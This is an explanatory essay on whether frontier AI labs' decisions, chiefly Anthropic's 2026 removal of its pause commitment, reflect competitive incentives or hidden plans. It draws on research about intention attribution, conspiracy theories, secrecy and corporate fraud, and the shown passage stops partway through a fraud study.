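# Incentives versus strategic intent as explanations of how frontier AI labs behave

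## What does "never attribute to evil genius" mean?

"Never attribute to evil genius" is a rule of thumb for explaining what powerful organisations do. People who follow it look first for a mundane explanation, one that doesn't require a firm-wide plan, such as competition, habit, error or internal disputes. They suspect a clever long-term plot only if those causes can't explain what happened. The rule is relevant to frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because outsiders see little of how these companies make decisions and have to infer their motives from public acts.

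### A weakened promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its own AI. Since September 2023 the policy had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also turned some of its most demanding security measures into "industry-wide recommendations" that it no longer promises to adopt alone. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular public Risk Reports and a list of non-binding safety goals.

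One possible explanation is that Anthropic planned the change from the start, winning recruits and goodwill with a commitment that its leaders always expected to drop. Zvi Mowshowitz collects the closest evidence for this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. If senior staff believed that wrongly, Mowshowitz argues, Anthropic "benefited enormously" from their belief, and outsiders should not treat this as an accident. But a benefit seen in 2026 does not show that Anthropic intended it in 2023. The policy did have an exit clause from the start, at first only for an "extreme emergency" and more broadly from the second version on, but such a clause is as consistent with ordinary legal caution as with a plan to abandon the commitment.

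Competition is a second explanation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced a similar worry, that no lab can slow down alone without help from regulators. If this explanation is right, another lab in the same position would have done much the same, whatever its leaders had originally wanted.

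The change may also have been routine. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "living document", and its list of versions (2026) shows four more, 3.1 to 3.4, by early July. Mowshowitz thinks it misleading to present the February change as a natural extension of that habit. The objection has force, because a habit of revising explains why there was a version 3.0 but not why Anthropic removed the pause commitment in particular.

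The last answer is internal politics, meaning bargaining among people and groups in a firm who want different things. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for it for about a year. He describes departments with different priorities and beliefs, and colleagues who disagreed about what the existing security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it required less. The people assessing risk were also under pressure. Williams and Freund point out that a finding of dangerous capability would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to make the finding. Still, Karnofsky does not describe a fight between factions, and the chief executive and board approved the new policy unanimously.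 He documents persistent advocacy, which is weaker evidence of bargaining than a split vote would be.

These answers overlap, and observers readily add others. By the next morning, several Slashdot readers had decided that Anthropic was giving in to the Pentagon in their dispute over military uses of its models. Karnofsky's year of lobbying makes that a poor explanation of the change, though the dispute could still have affected the timing.

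### Who runs and funds the labs

The labs differ a good deal in ownership. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to rich companies that fund them and earn most of their money from advertising. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later took large sums from Microsoft and other investors. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and raised money from outside investors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose alongside returns to shareholders. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

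This matters for any claim that "the lab" planned something, because somebody has to have made the plan. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a plan there could be largely his own. At Google DeepMind, the parent company would at least have to tolerate the plan, and at Anthropic, the board and now public shareholders would have to as well.

### Where the wording comes from

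The "evil genius" version has no known author, but similar sayings do. The best known is Hanlon's razor: "Never attribute to malice that which can be adequately explained by stupidity." In philosophy, a razor is a rule for eliminating unlikely explanations. Hanlon's appeared in 1980 in *Murphy's Law Book Two*, Arthur Bloch's collection of joke laws. Status-Q's *Hanlon's Razor* (2001) reproduces an email from Joseph Bigler, who identifies the author as a late friend, Robert J. Hanlon of Scranton, Pennsylvania. Bigler says that the publishers had invited the public to send in laws, and that Hanlon won ten copies of the book for his.

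The thought appears earlier in Robert Heinlein's 1941 story "Logic of Empire", where one character tells another, "You have attributed conditions to villainy that simply result from stupidity." Heinlein called this mistake the "devil theory", according to *Hanlon's Razor*, an entry in the Jargon File. The Jargon File is a glossary of programmers' slang that helped make the saying popular. Its editors guess that programmers like the saying because they work every day in systems built by well-intentioned but short-sighted people.

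Stupidity is an odd explanation for the conduct of firms full of capable people. Douglas Hubbard, who writes on measurement and risk, offered a replacement for the razor in *The "Four Horsemen" of Risk Management*, a chapter of his book *The Failure of Risk Management*. He advises against blaming malice or stupidity for what "moderately rational individuals following incentives in a complex system" can explain. Hubbard was writing about the search for culprits after disasters such as the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that people who pursue their own interests without central coordination can produce results that look to some observers like proof of a conspiracy and to others like mass ignorance. The second edition repeats the argument and adds the crashes of Boeing's 737 aircraft as an example.

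Two other variants question whether people are acting on a plan, and leave open whether they mean harm. The commentator Ramesh Ponnuru, quoted in Econlib (2016), suggested a political corollary: "Never attribute to strategy what can be explained by emotion." In *4 D Chess*, the marketing writer Seth Godin considers rivals, such as a local business, a publisher or an enemy general, who seem to be playing a long game and anticipating every countermove. Godin thinks it is far more likely that they are "simply winging it".

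### Two accusations in one phrase

"Evil genius" therefore accuses someone of bad intent and credits them with exceptional foresight. Hanlon's razor is a defence against the first claim, and Godin's post is a defence against the second. Either claim can be true without the other, which gives four combinations, shown here as possible accounts of Anthropic's pause commitment.

| | Ordinary or poor foresight | Exceptional foresight |
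|---|---|---|
| Bad intent | Malicious bungler: leaders knowingly oversell the commitment to win trust, with no idea how they will get out of it | Evil genius: leaders oversell it in 2023, having already worked out when and how to drop it |
| Good intent | Well-meaning muddler: leaders mean it, misjudge their rivals and governments, and retreat | Well-meaning master planner: leaders make it so that rivals and lawmakers will copy it, and foresee when it will have done its work |

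Anthropic's public account falls mostly in the lower left. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, wrote that "we misjudged" the political environment. A small part of the account belongs in the lower right, because the company had hoped that others would copy its framework, and eleven did, by Williams and Freund's count. If Mowshowitz's complaint is right, it suggests the upper row but not necessarily the right-hand column, since employees can let a flattering impression stand for years without anyone having thought about how it will end.

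Ruling out the evil genius still leaves the other three cells, and arguments about the labs often go wrong here. Evidence that executives were improvising doesn't show that they were honest, and sincere executives can still have a plan. The rows also oversimplify, since much commercial conduct involves neither a wish to do harm nor much concern to prevent it.

### Strategic intent

Management theory has a more exact term for the planning half of the phrase, "strategic intent", which Gary Hamel and C. K. Prahalad introduced in a 1989 article in *Harvard Business Review*. They argued that Western companies were wasting energy reproducing cost and quality advantages that their global competitors already had. Some of those competitors had instead begun with a goal well beyond their present resources, then set their staff a series of nearer challenges to close the gap.

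Canon was one of their examples. HBR Italia's *The Timeless Strategic Value of Unrealistic Goals* (2012) recounts that in the early 1970s Canon was an upstart in photocopiers and Xerox was the undisputed leader. Canon's stated aim was "Beat Xerox". According to the synopsis of the article at the bookseller Powell's, one of the nearer challenges was to build a personal copier that could sell for $1,000. Vijay Govindarajan of the Tuck School of Business describes the method as operating "from the future backward", meaning that leaders set the distant goal first, disregard present scarcity, and ask what they must be able to do next.

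Applied to AI labs, strategic intent is a goal that a firm's leaders hold for years and deliberately fit its separate decisions to. Managing Research Library's glossary entry on *strategic intent* stresses clarity about ends and flexibility about means. Canon's managers therefore needed a fixed aim and persistence, but they did not need to foresee every product or every response from Xerox. Showing that a lab had no step-by-step plan refutes the claim that its leaders were geniuses, but not the claim that they had strategic intent.

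Strategic intent need not be secret either. Canon's goal was useful because employees knew it and could work towards it. A hidden plan is strategic intent that the leaders conceal or deny, and anyone who alleges such a plan has to show both the goal and the concealment.

### Why "incentives or intent" is partly a false choice

An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes one choice better than another for the person or firm choosing. It usually takes effect because somebody notices it and acts on it. Kaplan looked at what rivals were doing and judged a one-sided promise pointless. Karnofsky wanted the change and worked for it, and the board approved it. Deleting the pause commitment was therefore intentional, in the sense that it was not an accident, under every explanation above, including the competitive one.

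Even if a system's purpose is what it does, as some people say, the two explanations still differ in a way that matters for predicting a lab's next decision. They disagree about whether the firm's leaders shared a goal that this decision served, and whether they held it years earlier. The hidden-plan account requires that leaders already expected, in September 2023 or soon after, to drop the promise when it became burdensome. On the competitive account, they could have meant the promise and changed course when neither rivals nor governments followed.

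Two people who knew the policy well had different ideas of how firmly it bound the company. Karnofsky, who in 2023 did not yet work at Anthropic but was helping the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the general idea of such policies, writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal and that he always regarded the original as a "v1". Evan Hubinger, who already worked at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear". This difference is some evidence against the theory of a firm-wide plan, but it doesn't rule it out, since leaders can have a plan that their staff know nothing about.

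A lab can also carry out a plan by changing its competitors' incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and benefits from it, so its competitors have a reason to follow. He says he asked new recruits who came because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterwards. This is a chief executive's favourable account of his own strategy, but if it is accurate, then in the same events Anthropic is carrying out a plan and its rivals are responding to an incentive.

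The same essay announced a costly step in the opposite direction from February's. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next models from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said that the company would use the time to protect the next model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. That rise is evidence of a plan only if somebody at Anthropic expected it and chose the delay partly for that reason.

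## Do observers see more planning than there is?

When Anthropic postponed training its next models, outsiders could only guess whether its leaders had motives beyond the ones they gave. Much of the psychological evidence on how people make such guesses suggests that they are quick to see intention and bad motives, especially in opponents and after a bad result. But some of these findings have held up much better than others, and few concern firms.

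### The chairman who didn't care

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story about a company. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The other version is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care at all about helping it.

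Of the people who read the first version, 82% said the chairman had intentionally harmed the environment, while 23% of those who read the second said he had intentionally helped it. His attitude is the same in both stories, so participants seem to have been responding to whether the result was good or bad. To check whether this was peculiar to companies, Knobe gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had done that intentionally, compared with 30% when it took them out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, participants rated the blame the character deserved at an average of 4.8 out of 6, and the praise at 1.4.

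Later studies have found an even larger difference. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychological studies in many laboratories, gave the chairman story to 7,982 people. The gap between the two groups was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's original. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) used a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, of whom 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% the benefit. The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among managers, who might be expected to be more forgiving because they know how often decisions have effects that nobody was aiming at. This analysis was exploratory.

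There is less agreement about what the result means. One suggestion is that participants don't believe the chairman acted intentionally, and say he did only because a "no" would seem to excuse him. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, tested this by asking 67 people to rank four statements about him. About 52% ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame. Another 21% preferred the statement that he harmed it knowingly but not intentionally, and deserved blame. Both statements condemn him, so a wish to condemn him can't explain why more people chose the first. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) uses six studies to dispute the claim that blame distorts judgements of intention. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues say scholars still disagree about whether participants are making a mistake.

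Whoever is right, the chairman knew about the harm and accepted it, but he did not scheme to cause it, and Knobe did not ask participants whether he had planned it. The experiment therefore shows how readily people call a harm intentional when someone merely foresaw it, not whether they imagine a plan behind it. Someone who says that an AI lab "deliberately" weakened a safeguard may mean only that its leaders knew what the effect would be and went ahead. That charge can be serious and accurate even if the leaders had no strategic intent.

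### Accidents and bad motives

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that adults treat every action as intentional by default and need extra thought to conclude otherwise. In the first of three studies, participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe either an accident or a deliberate act. The half who had to answer quickly judged more of the actions to be intentional. In the second study, participants described such actions in their own words, and often described even those that usually happen by accident, such as breaking a vase, as intentional. In the third, participants who had to sort actions into intentional and unintentional later remembered more of the unintentional ones than a comparison group did. Rosset took this as a sign that they had thought harder about those actions.

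Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, could not reproduce the effect of time pressure. Their hurried participants were no more likely than the others to call an ambiguous action intentional. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones, the reverse of what Rosset's theory predicts. The idea of a general bias towards seeing intention therefore has much weaker support than Knobe's finding. It also matters less for AI labs, because observers disagree about why Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, not about whether it did so on purpose.

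Research on motives is closer to that question. In a 2005 study of moral and political disagreements, Glenn Reeder and colleagues found that people tend to attribute self-interest and other negative motives to their opponents. *Hanlon's Razor* (Ballantyne and Ditto, 2021) reports that this tendency was strongest among the people most involved in an issue. Reeder's participants were also "wary of hidden motives in the opposition" and doubted that their opponents understood their own motives. The people who follow AI labs most closely often have strong views about them, so this finding gives them some reason to be careful with their suspicions.

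Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020), in *The worst-motive fallacy*, gave 323 participants fictional stories in which a character had to choose between actions that served different motives. Participants expected the character to act on the worst motive, and to do something worse than they would choose themselves. Their everyday example is a neighbour who plays loud music. You may assume that he doesn't care about you, when he actually thinks you like the music too.

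Their second experiment, which was preregistered and had 967 participants, repeated the test with a wider range of stories. The worst-motive result appeared again for the original stories but not for the new ones, so it may depend on details of the original set. Participants still expected the characters to behave worse than they themselves would. Ballantyne and Ditto cite the worst-motive result without mentioning that it failed to replicate with the new stories. There may also be a more general reason for caution, since *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) argues that the structure of social psychology leads the field to portray human nature too darkly.

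### Rivals look more coordinated than they are

None of these experiments tested whether people overestimate how well a large organisation coordinates its actions. The political scientist Robert Jervis hypothesised in 1968 that states make this mistake about each other. The ninth hypothesis in his list of ways states misread each other is that they see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". He repeated the point in a 1976 book, which is summarised in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide.

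Jervis thought much of the error comes from unfamiliarity. Outsiders know little about how another government makes policy and see only the result. They find it simplest to give it a rational explanation, even though they know one would not fit their own government's policies. They therefore underestimate how much of what they see comes from internal bargaining, misunderstandings or subordinates who ignore instructions.

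One of Jervis's examples is the dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s. Both governments were trying to settle it, but their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Leaders in each capital tended to assume that their own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's actions reflected official policy, so each became more suspicious of the other. Jervis also mentions labour disputes, in which managers may wrongly believe that union headquarters is directing the local union, while workers may wrongly believe that the company's head office is directing local managers. In the US House of Representatives, Democrats and Republicans each tended to see the other party as more disciplined, so at least one of them was mistaken.

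Outsiders are in much the same position with AI labs. They see model releases and policy documents, but not the arguments that came before them. Most outsiders had no way of knowing that Karnofsky had spent a year pushing for changes to Anthropic's policy until he described it. However, Jervis's evidence is a set of historical examples, and he did not count how often states that suspected a coordinated plan were right. His hypothesis is a good reason to ask about disagreements inside a lab, but it provides no estimate of how often outsiders wrongly suspect a plan.

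### Does the bias justify the rule?

Ballantyne, a philosopher, and Ditto, a psychologist, ask whether findings about biased judgement make Hanlon's razor good advice. Their more exact version says that when either a moral or an epistemic defect could plausibly explain someone's error, you should not blame the moral defect if the epistemic one is an adequate explanation. Epistemic defects are whatever keeps a person from the truth, such as missing information, poor reasoning or circumstances that would mislead even a careful thinker. Moral defects include ill will and cruelty, but also pride, prejudice and unwarranted self-interest. The rule doesn't apply when only one kind of explanation is plausible, as with a mistake in simple arithmetic.

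Hanlon's razor differs slightly from the rule "never attribute to evil genius". Suppose a lab cuts its safety testing short to release a model before a rival does. Ballantyne and Ditto would probably count that as malice in their broad sense, because it looks like unwarranted self-interest. The explanation is still mundane, since competition can produce the decision without any long-term plan. Someone could therefore conclude that Hanlon's razor is wrong about this lab without attributing the lab's decision to evil genius.

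The first defence of the razor that Ballantyne and Ditto examine is that it makes people more accurate. It has two premises:

1. In some kinds of conflict, people's negative moral judgements are systematically biased.
2. If they are biased, following the razor can make those judgements more accurate.

Ballantyne and Ditto accept the first premise for the sake of argument, based on Reeder's work and similar studies. They think the second is sometimes true, because looking for honest mistakes pushes people against the bias. But they point out that warning people about a bias often fails to remove it and can backfire, and they know of no research that tests the razor directly.

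They also object that a bias towards seeing malice does not show that mistakes are more common than malice. Suppose 60 of 100 disputed acts come from bad motives, and observers see bad motives in those 60 and in 20 others. These observers are biased, and they make 20 errors. If they apply the razor and then see bad motives in only 30 of the 60 real cases and in none of the others, they avoid the 20 old errors but make 30 new ones.

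Ballantyne and Ditto use real examples to argue that the razor oversimplifies human error. The actions of Pol Pot, who led the Khmer Rouge during the Cambodian genocide, are better explained by malice than by stupidity. Richard Nixon's directive to break into the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist, to find damaging information about the Pentagon Papers whistleblower, was plausibly both stupid and bad. And in many disputes one side has made no error, so neither explanation applies to it.

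The second defence is that the razor makes people more charitable, whether or not it makes them more accurate. People who attribute a conflict to different goals and motives tend to be less cooperative, civil and tolerant, and the razor might stop them from doing so. Ballantyne and Ditto illustrate its appeal with a story that Joe Biden told at Yale in 2015. As a senator in the 1970s, Biden had complained that Jesse Helms, who opposed a disability bill, didn't care about disabled people. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, replied that Helms and his wife had adopted a disabled teenager, and advised Biden to question other people's judgement but never their motives.

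Ballantyne and Ditto doubt that Hanlon's razor reliably makes people kinder. Someone who decides that an opponent is merely ignorant may then blame him for his ignorance. Thinking about several possible motives can also make people more suspicious and less friendly. Even if the razor did make people kinder, that would be a poor reason for a regulator or journalist to rely on it when investigating a lab, because they need to know what happened.

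People with bad motives may also exploit the rule by pretending to be confused or uninformed, a tactic that Ballantyne and Ditto sum up as "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." Bowman's statement that Anthropic misjudged the political environment may be sincere. But a company that had planned the change would have a reason to say the same thing, so the statement by itself can't show whether the change was planned.

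Jervis saw a similar problem with governments, which he thought generally see other states as more hostile than they are. But he thought correcting for this would not always be wise, because trusting an enemy might do more harm than an unnecessary period of tension. Ballantyne and Ditto conclude that it is a mistake to favor either malice or stupidity by default, and that people should try to become better at telling them apart. They admit that the razor includes no method for doing this.

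### From people to firms

Apart from Jervis's examples, most of this research is about how people judge individuals. Even Knobe asked about the chairman, not the company. Applying the findings to a lab with thousands of employees means assuming that observers treat it roughly as a single person with one set of motives. If they do, they could misjudge it more than they would an individual, because a firm has more trouble sticking to one goal than a person does. But firms have executives whose job is to coordinate everyone else, and a company such as Meta, where one person controls most of the votes, may be about as centralised as it looks.

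A bias among observers also cannot show that intent is absent in a particular case, since suspicious people are sometimes right. The research does justify giving little weight to the mere impression that a lab's decisions fit together, because observers might well have that impression whether or not there was a plan. It gives no reason to discount an internal memo in which executives set out the plan.

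Observers can also trust a firm too much, perhaps especially when they belong to it or admire it. Ballantyne and Ditto describe a 2014 study by Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges, who found that people think their own group is motivated more by love than by hate, and other groups more by hate than by love. An AI lab's staff and supporters might therefore see an innocent explanation for a decision that its critics see as part of a plot. The Anthropic employees who, by Habryka's account, believed that the safety policy was binding on the company could be an example, although they may have had good reasons to believe it.

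None of these studies measured trust in an admired company, so the strength of this opposite bias is hard to judge. Knobe's participants gave the chairman little credit for helping the environment, but he had said he didn't care about it. Frontier AI labs usually say they care a great deal about safety, and people may judge a good or bad side effect differently when the company responsible says it cares.

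## Is a hidden plan unlikely before any evidence is in?

Biased observers are sometimes right, so we can't infer from the psychology how often a lab really has a hidden plan. Some people argue that a hidden plan must be unlikely because it requires several things to be true at once, and any of them might be false. If this argument works, we have a reason to prefer mundane explanations before looking at the details of a case.

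### Multiplying the parts

Suppose an AI lab promises to pause if its models become too dangerous, then drops the promise three years later. A hidden plan explains this only if the lab's leaders intended to carry it out, had enough foresight and control over their firm to do so, and kept it secret. The left half of this table gives each of these four conditions an invented probability.

| Hidden plan | Probability | Mundane explanation | Probability |
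|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders intend from the start to drop the promise | 0.5 | Leaders intend to keep the promise | 0.5 |
| They foresee when it will become a burden and how to get out of it | 0.4 | Rivals and governments fail to follow their example | 0.6 |
| They have enough control to bring the board and staff along | 0.5 | Leaders decide that pausing alone is pointless | 0.5 |
| Nobody reveals the plan | 0.5 | They drop the promise openly instead of quietly ignoring it | 0.4 |
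| All four | 0.05 | All four | 0.06 |

Each probability is conditional on the rows above it being true. The 0.4 for foresight, for example, is the chance that leaders who have the intent also have the foresight. Leaders who are good at predicting their rivals may also be good at keeping secrets, and ignoring such a connection would make the plan look less likely than it is.

The hidden plan has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the mundane explanation, which also has several parts, has a probability of only 0.06. The hidden plan's low probability is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it. Both numbers are low because the lab could have done many other things, such as keeping its promise. Once it has dropped the promise, those possibilities are ruled out. If these two explanations were the only ones left, the hidden plan would have a probability of 0.05 ÷ 0.11, or about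 45%.

People who prefer mundane explanations can reasonably reply that there are many of them. Competition, routine, error and internal politics could each have led to the same decision in several ways, and all those chances add up. But hidden plans come in many versions too. A fair comparison sets all the plans against all the mundane explanations, or one detailed story against an equally detailed one, not a step-by-step plot against the single word "competition".

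The result also depends heavily on the kind of plan the critic has in mind. Canon's managers didn't need to foresee every move by Xerox, and a founder with most of the votes doesn't need to win over a board. If foresight rises to 0.8, and control and secrecy to 0.9 each, the plan's probability increases from 5% to about 32%. Nobody has measured any of these numbers for an AI lab.

### Plans that fail

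The philosopher Karl Popper gave an older reason to doubt that leaders have so much foresight and control. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he criticised what he called "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted it and conspired to bring it about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Popper accepted that conspiracies happen but thought few succeed, because few things turn out exactly as anyone intended. He wanted social science to explain consequences nobody foresaw.

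Pigden (1995) replies in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* that Popper is refuting a view hardly anyone holds, namely that successful conspirators are behind every social phenomenon. Someone who suspects one company of one plan can agree with Popper that this view is false and still be right about the company.

Pigden also denies that failure counts against the existence of a plan. Watergate went badly wrong but was still a conspiracy, and a long plan can succeed at many steps before failing at the last. Some conspiracies succeed completely. In 1688 William of Orange assembled an invasion force without revealing its purpose, and leading officers of James II arranged in advance to desert their king. If an AI lab's leaders secretly aimed to dominate the market and failed, they would still have had a hidden plan. A critic therefore needs the table's row about control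 only to show that the plan caused the outcome, not that it existed.

Pigden's main example shows how to compare rival stories in equal detail. When George II became king of Great Britain in 1727, he put off announcing who would be his chief minister. Rival factions in Parliament competed for his favour by voting him a much larger Civil List, the public money that supported the monarch. Pigden considers three explanations:

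1. Somebody close to the king, probably Queen Caroline, realised that a delay would pay and arranged one.
2. The king really was undecided at first, and then somebody noticed the benefit and advised him to keep any decision to himself.
3. The king was slow to make up his mind, and he was lucky.

Lord Hervey, a courtier who described these events in his memoirs, would not choose between the first and third explanations, and warned that historians often mistake accident for prudence. Pigden thinks Popper's arguments give no reason to rule out the first in advance. Choosing among the three requires more evidence, such as notes between the king and queen or something another courtier overheard.

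Arguments about AI labs often leave out a middle possibility, in which leaders make a promise in good faith and only later notice that they benefit from letting people think it is stricter than it is.

### Would somebody have talked?

Secrecy is the one part of the argument that somebody has tried to measure. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, presents a model of how long a group can keep a secret. If p is the chance that any one insider exposes the secret in a given year, and N is the number of insiders, then the chance that it has come out by year t is:

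1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The probability that all N insiders stay quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one doesn't is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats the second probability as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The exponential is then the probability that the secret stays hidden for t years, and 1 minus the exponential is the probability that it comes out within that time.

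Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. He also counted insiders generously, using the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 for PRISM. PRISM gave the lowest value of p, about 0.000004, and the FBI case gave one about 60 times higher.

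With p at 0.000004, a secret with 1,000 insiders has about a 4% chance of coming out within ten years, and one with 20 insiders has about a 0.08% chance. With the FBI figure, the chances are about 89% for 1,000 insiders and 5% for 20. With either value, the model gives little reason to doubt that a few executives could keep a secret. The choice of p makes a large difference for a plan that hundreds of employees would have to know about.

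Grimes considered much larger secrets. He assumed that a faked moon landing would have needed 411,000 people, the peak workforce of NASA and its programmes, and calculated that the hoax would almost certainly have been exposed within four years. He thinks that when a conspiracy stays secret, it is probably because few people know about it.

The paper contained a mathematical mistake in how it treated groups that shrink as members die or leave. Three days after it appeared, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the chance that the secret had already come out fell over time for these groups, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula for these cases with one that adds up the changing risk year by year. The formula for a group of constant size was right, so the figures above still stand.

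The value of p is more disputed. Secrets that are still safe can't be in the sample, so p may be too high for secrets in general. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset it. Another commenter in the same discussion objected that three cases with such different results can't establish a general value. The journal's handling editor answered that three estimates are better than none.

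In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) criticises the headcounts because an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its people know a given secret. Correcting them raises the estimated chance of exposure for a small group. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew enough to expose PRISM, p would be about 0.0004, and a secret with 20 insiders would have about an 8% chance of coming out within ten years. That is a hundred times the earlier figure but still low.

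Hagen also points out that a leak doesn't always expose a secret. Before Edward Snowden revealed PRISM in 2013, an AT&T technician and two NSA employees had already disclosed parts of the agency's surveillance, with little effect. Snowden had documents to prove his claims. An AI lab could survive a former employee's accusation if the employee had no memo or recording to support it.

Hagen's objection about the Tuskegee study is less convincing. Grimes dated the secret from 1947, when penicillin was available and doctors withheld it, but the deception began in 1932. Hagen argues that if thousands of people kept a secret for 40 years, nobody can dismiss a theory about a secret of similar size and age. But by Grimes's formula, 6,700 people have about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret that long, so one such case doesn't refute the formula.

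*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which restates the model in its corrected form, describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that an insider is as likely to talk in the first year as in the tenth. This is another weakness of the model, and it matters particularly for AI labs, where staff can fall out with their managers or leave for a rival. Either could make them much more willing to talk.

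### When suspicion spreads

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, asks when people who look for a plot and find nothing should stop believing in it. He doesn't think any test can separate good conspiracy theories from bad ones in advance. Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly funded Nicaraguan rebels, had all the features he finds typical of unwarranted theories. They involved an official story, shady motives, well-kept secrets, links between seemingly unrelated events, and facts the official story didn't explain.

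Keeley also doesn't object that conspiracy theories are hard to refute. The leaders of a powerful organisation, unlike the particles a physicist studies, may be trying to mislead whoever investigates them. Missing or contrary evidence therefore damages a conspiracy theory less than it would damage a theory in physics.

In his view, a theory becomes unwarranted because of the number of people it ends up accusing. His example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. According to one theory, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms knew about the attack beforehand, failed to stop it and covered this up. The FBI investigated and reported no such thing, so believers had to add the FBI to the plot, and then the journalists who hadn't exposed it. Each addition makes the theory harder to believe, and if it keeps growing, its believers are left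 with no source they can trust about anything.

A theory that an AI lab has a hidden plan can start out well within Keeley's limits, because a plan that a few executives keep to themselves needs no help from outsiders. It exceeds those limits if regulators, outside evaluators and former employees all investigate and find nothing, and the critic concludes that they are all part of the plan. This objection applies only once people with real access have looked. If a lab lets nobody see how it makes decisions, outsiders' failure to find a plan is very little evidence that none exists.

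Keeley also makes a weaker claim, that modern bureaucracies leak too much to keep an explosive secret for long. Hagen answers that this claim rests mostly on a feeling of disbelief, since the public never hears about secrets that insiders tell only their families.

Philosophers disagree about whether conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class. The dominant view, which Pigden shares, is that people should judge each one on its own merits. *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) argues for more general suspicion.

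### How often companies deceive

A base rate, which is how often something occurs in a class of cases, is a better starting point than an invented probability. Nobody has a base rate for hidden plans at AI labs, but economists have estimated one for corporate fraud. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate that about 10% of large US public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and 2005 (95% confidence interval: 7% to 14%). They also estimate that only about a third of fraud is detected.

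Hagen doubts that anyone can know how many conspiracies stay hidden. Dyck and colleagues found a way to estimate this for fraud, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited roughly a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also had good reason to examine these companies closely.

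Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, and they made two assumptions:

1. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies.
2. The extra scrutiny uncovered all the fraud at Andersen's former clients.

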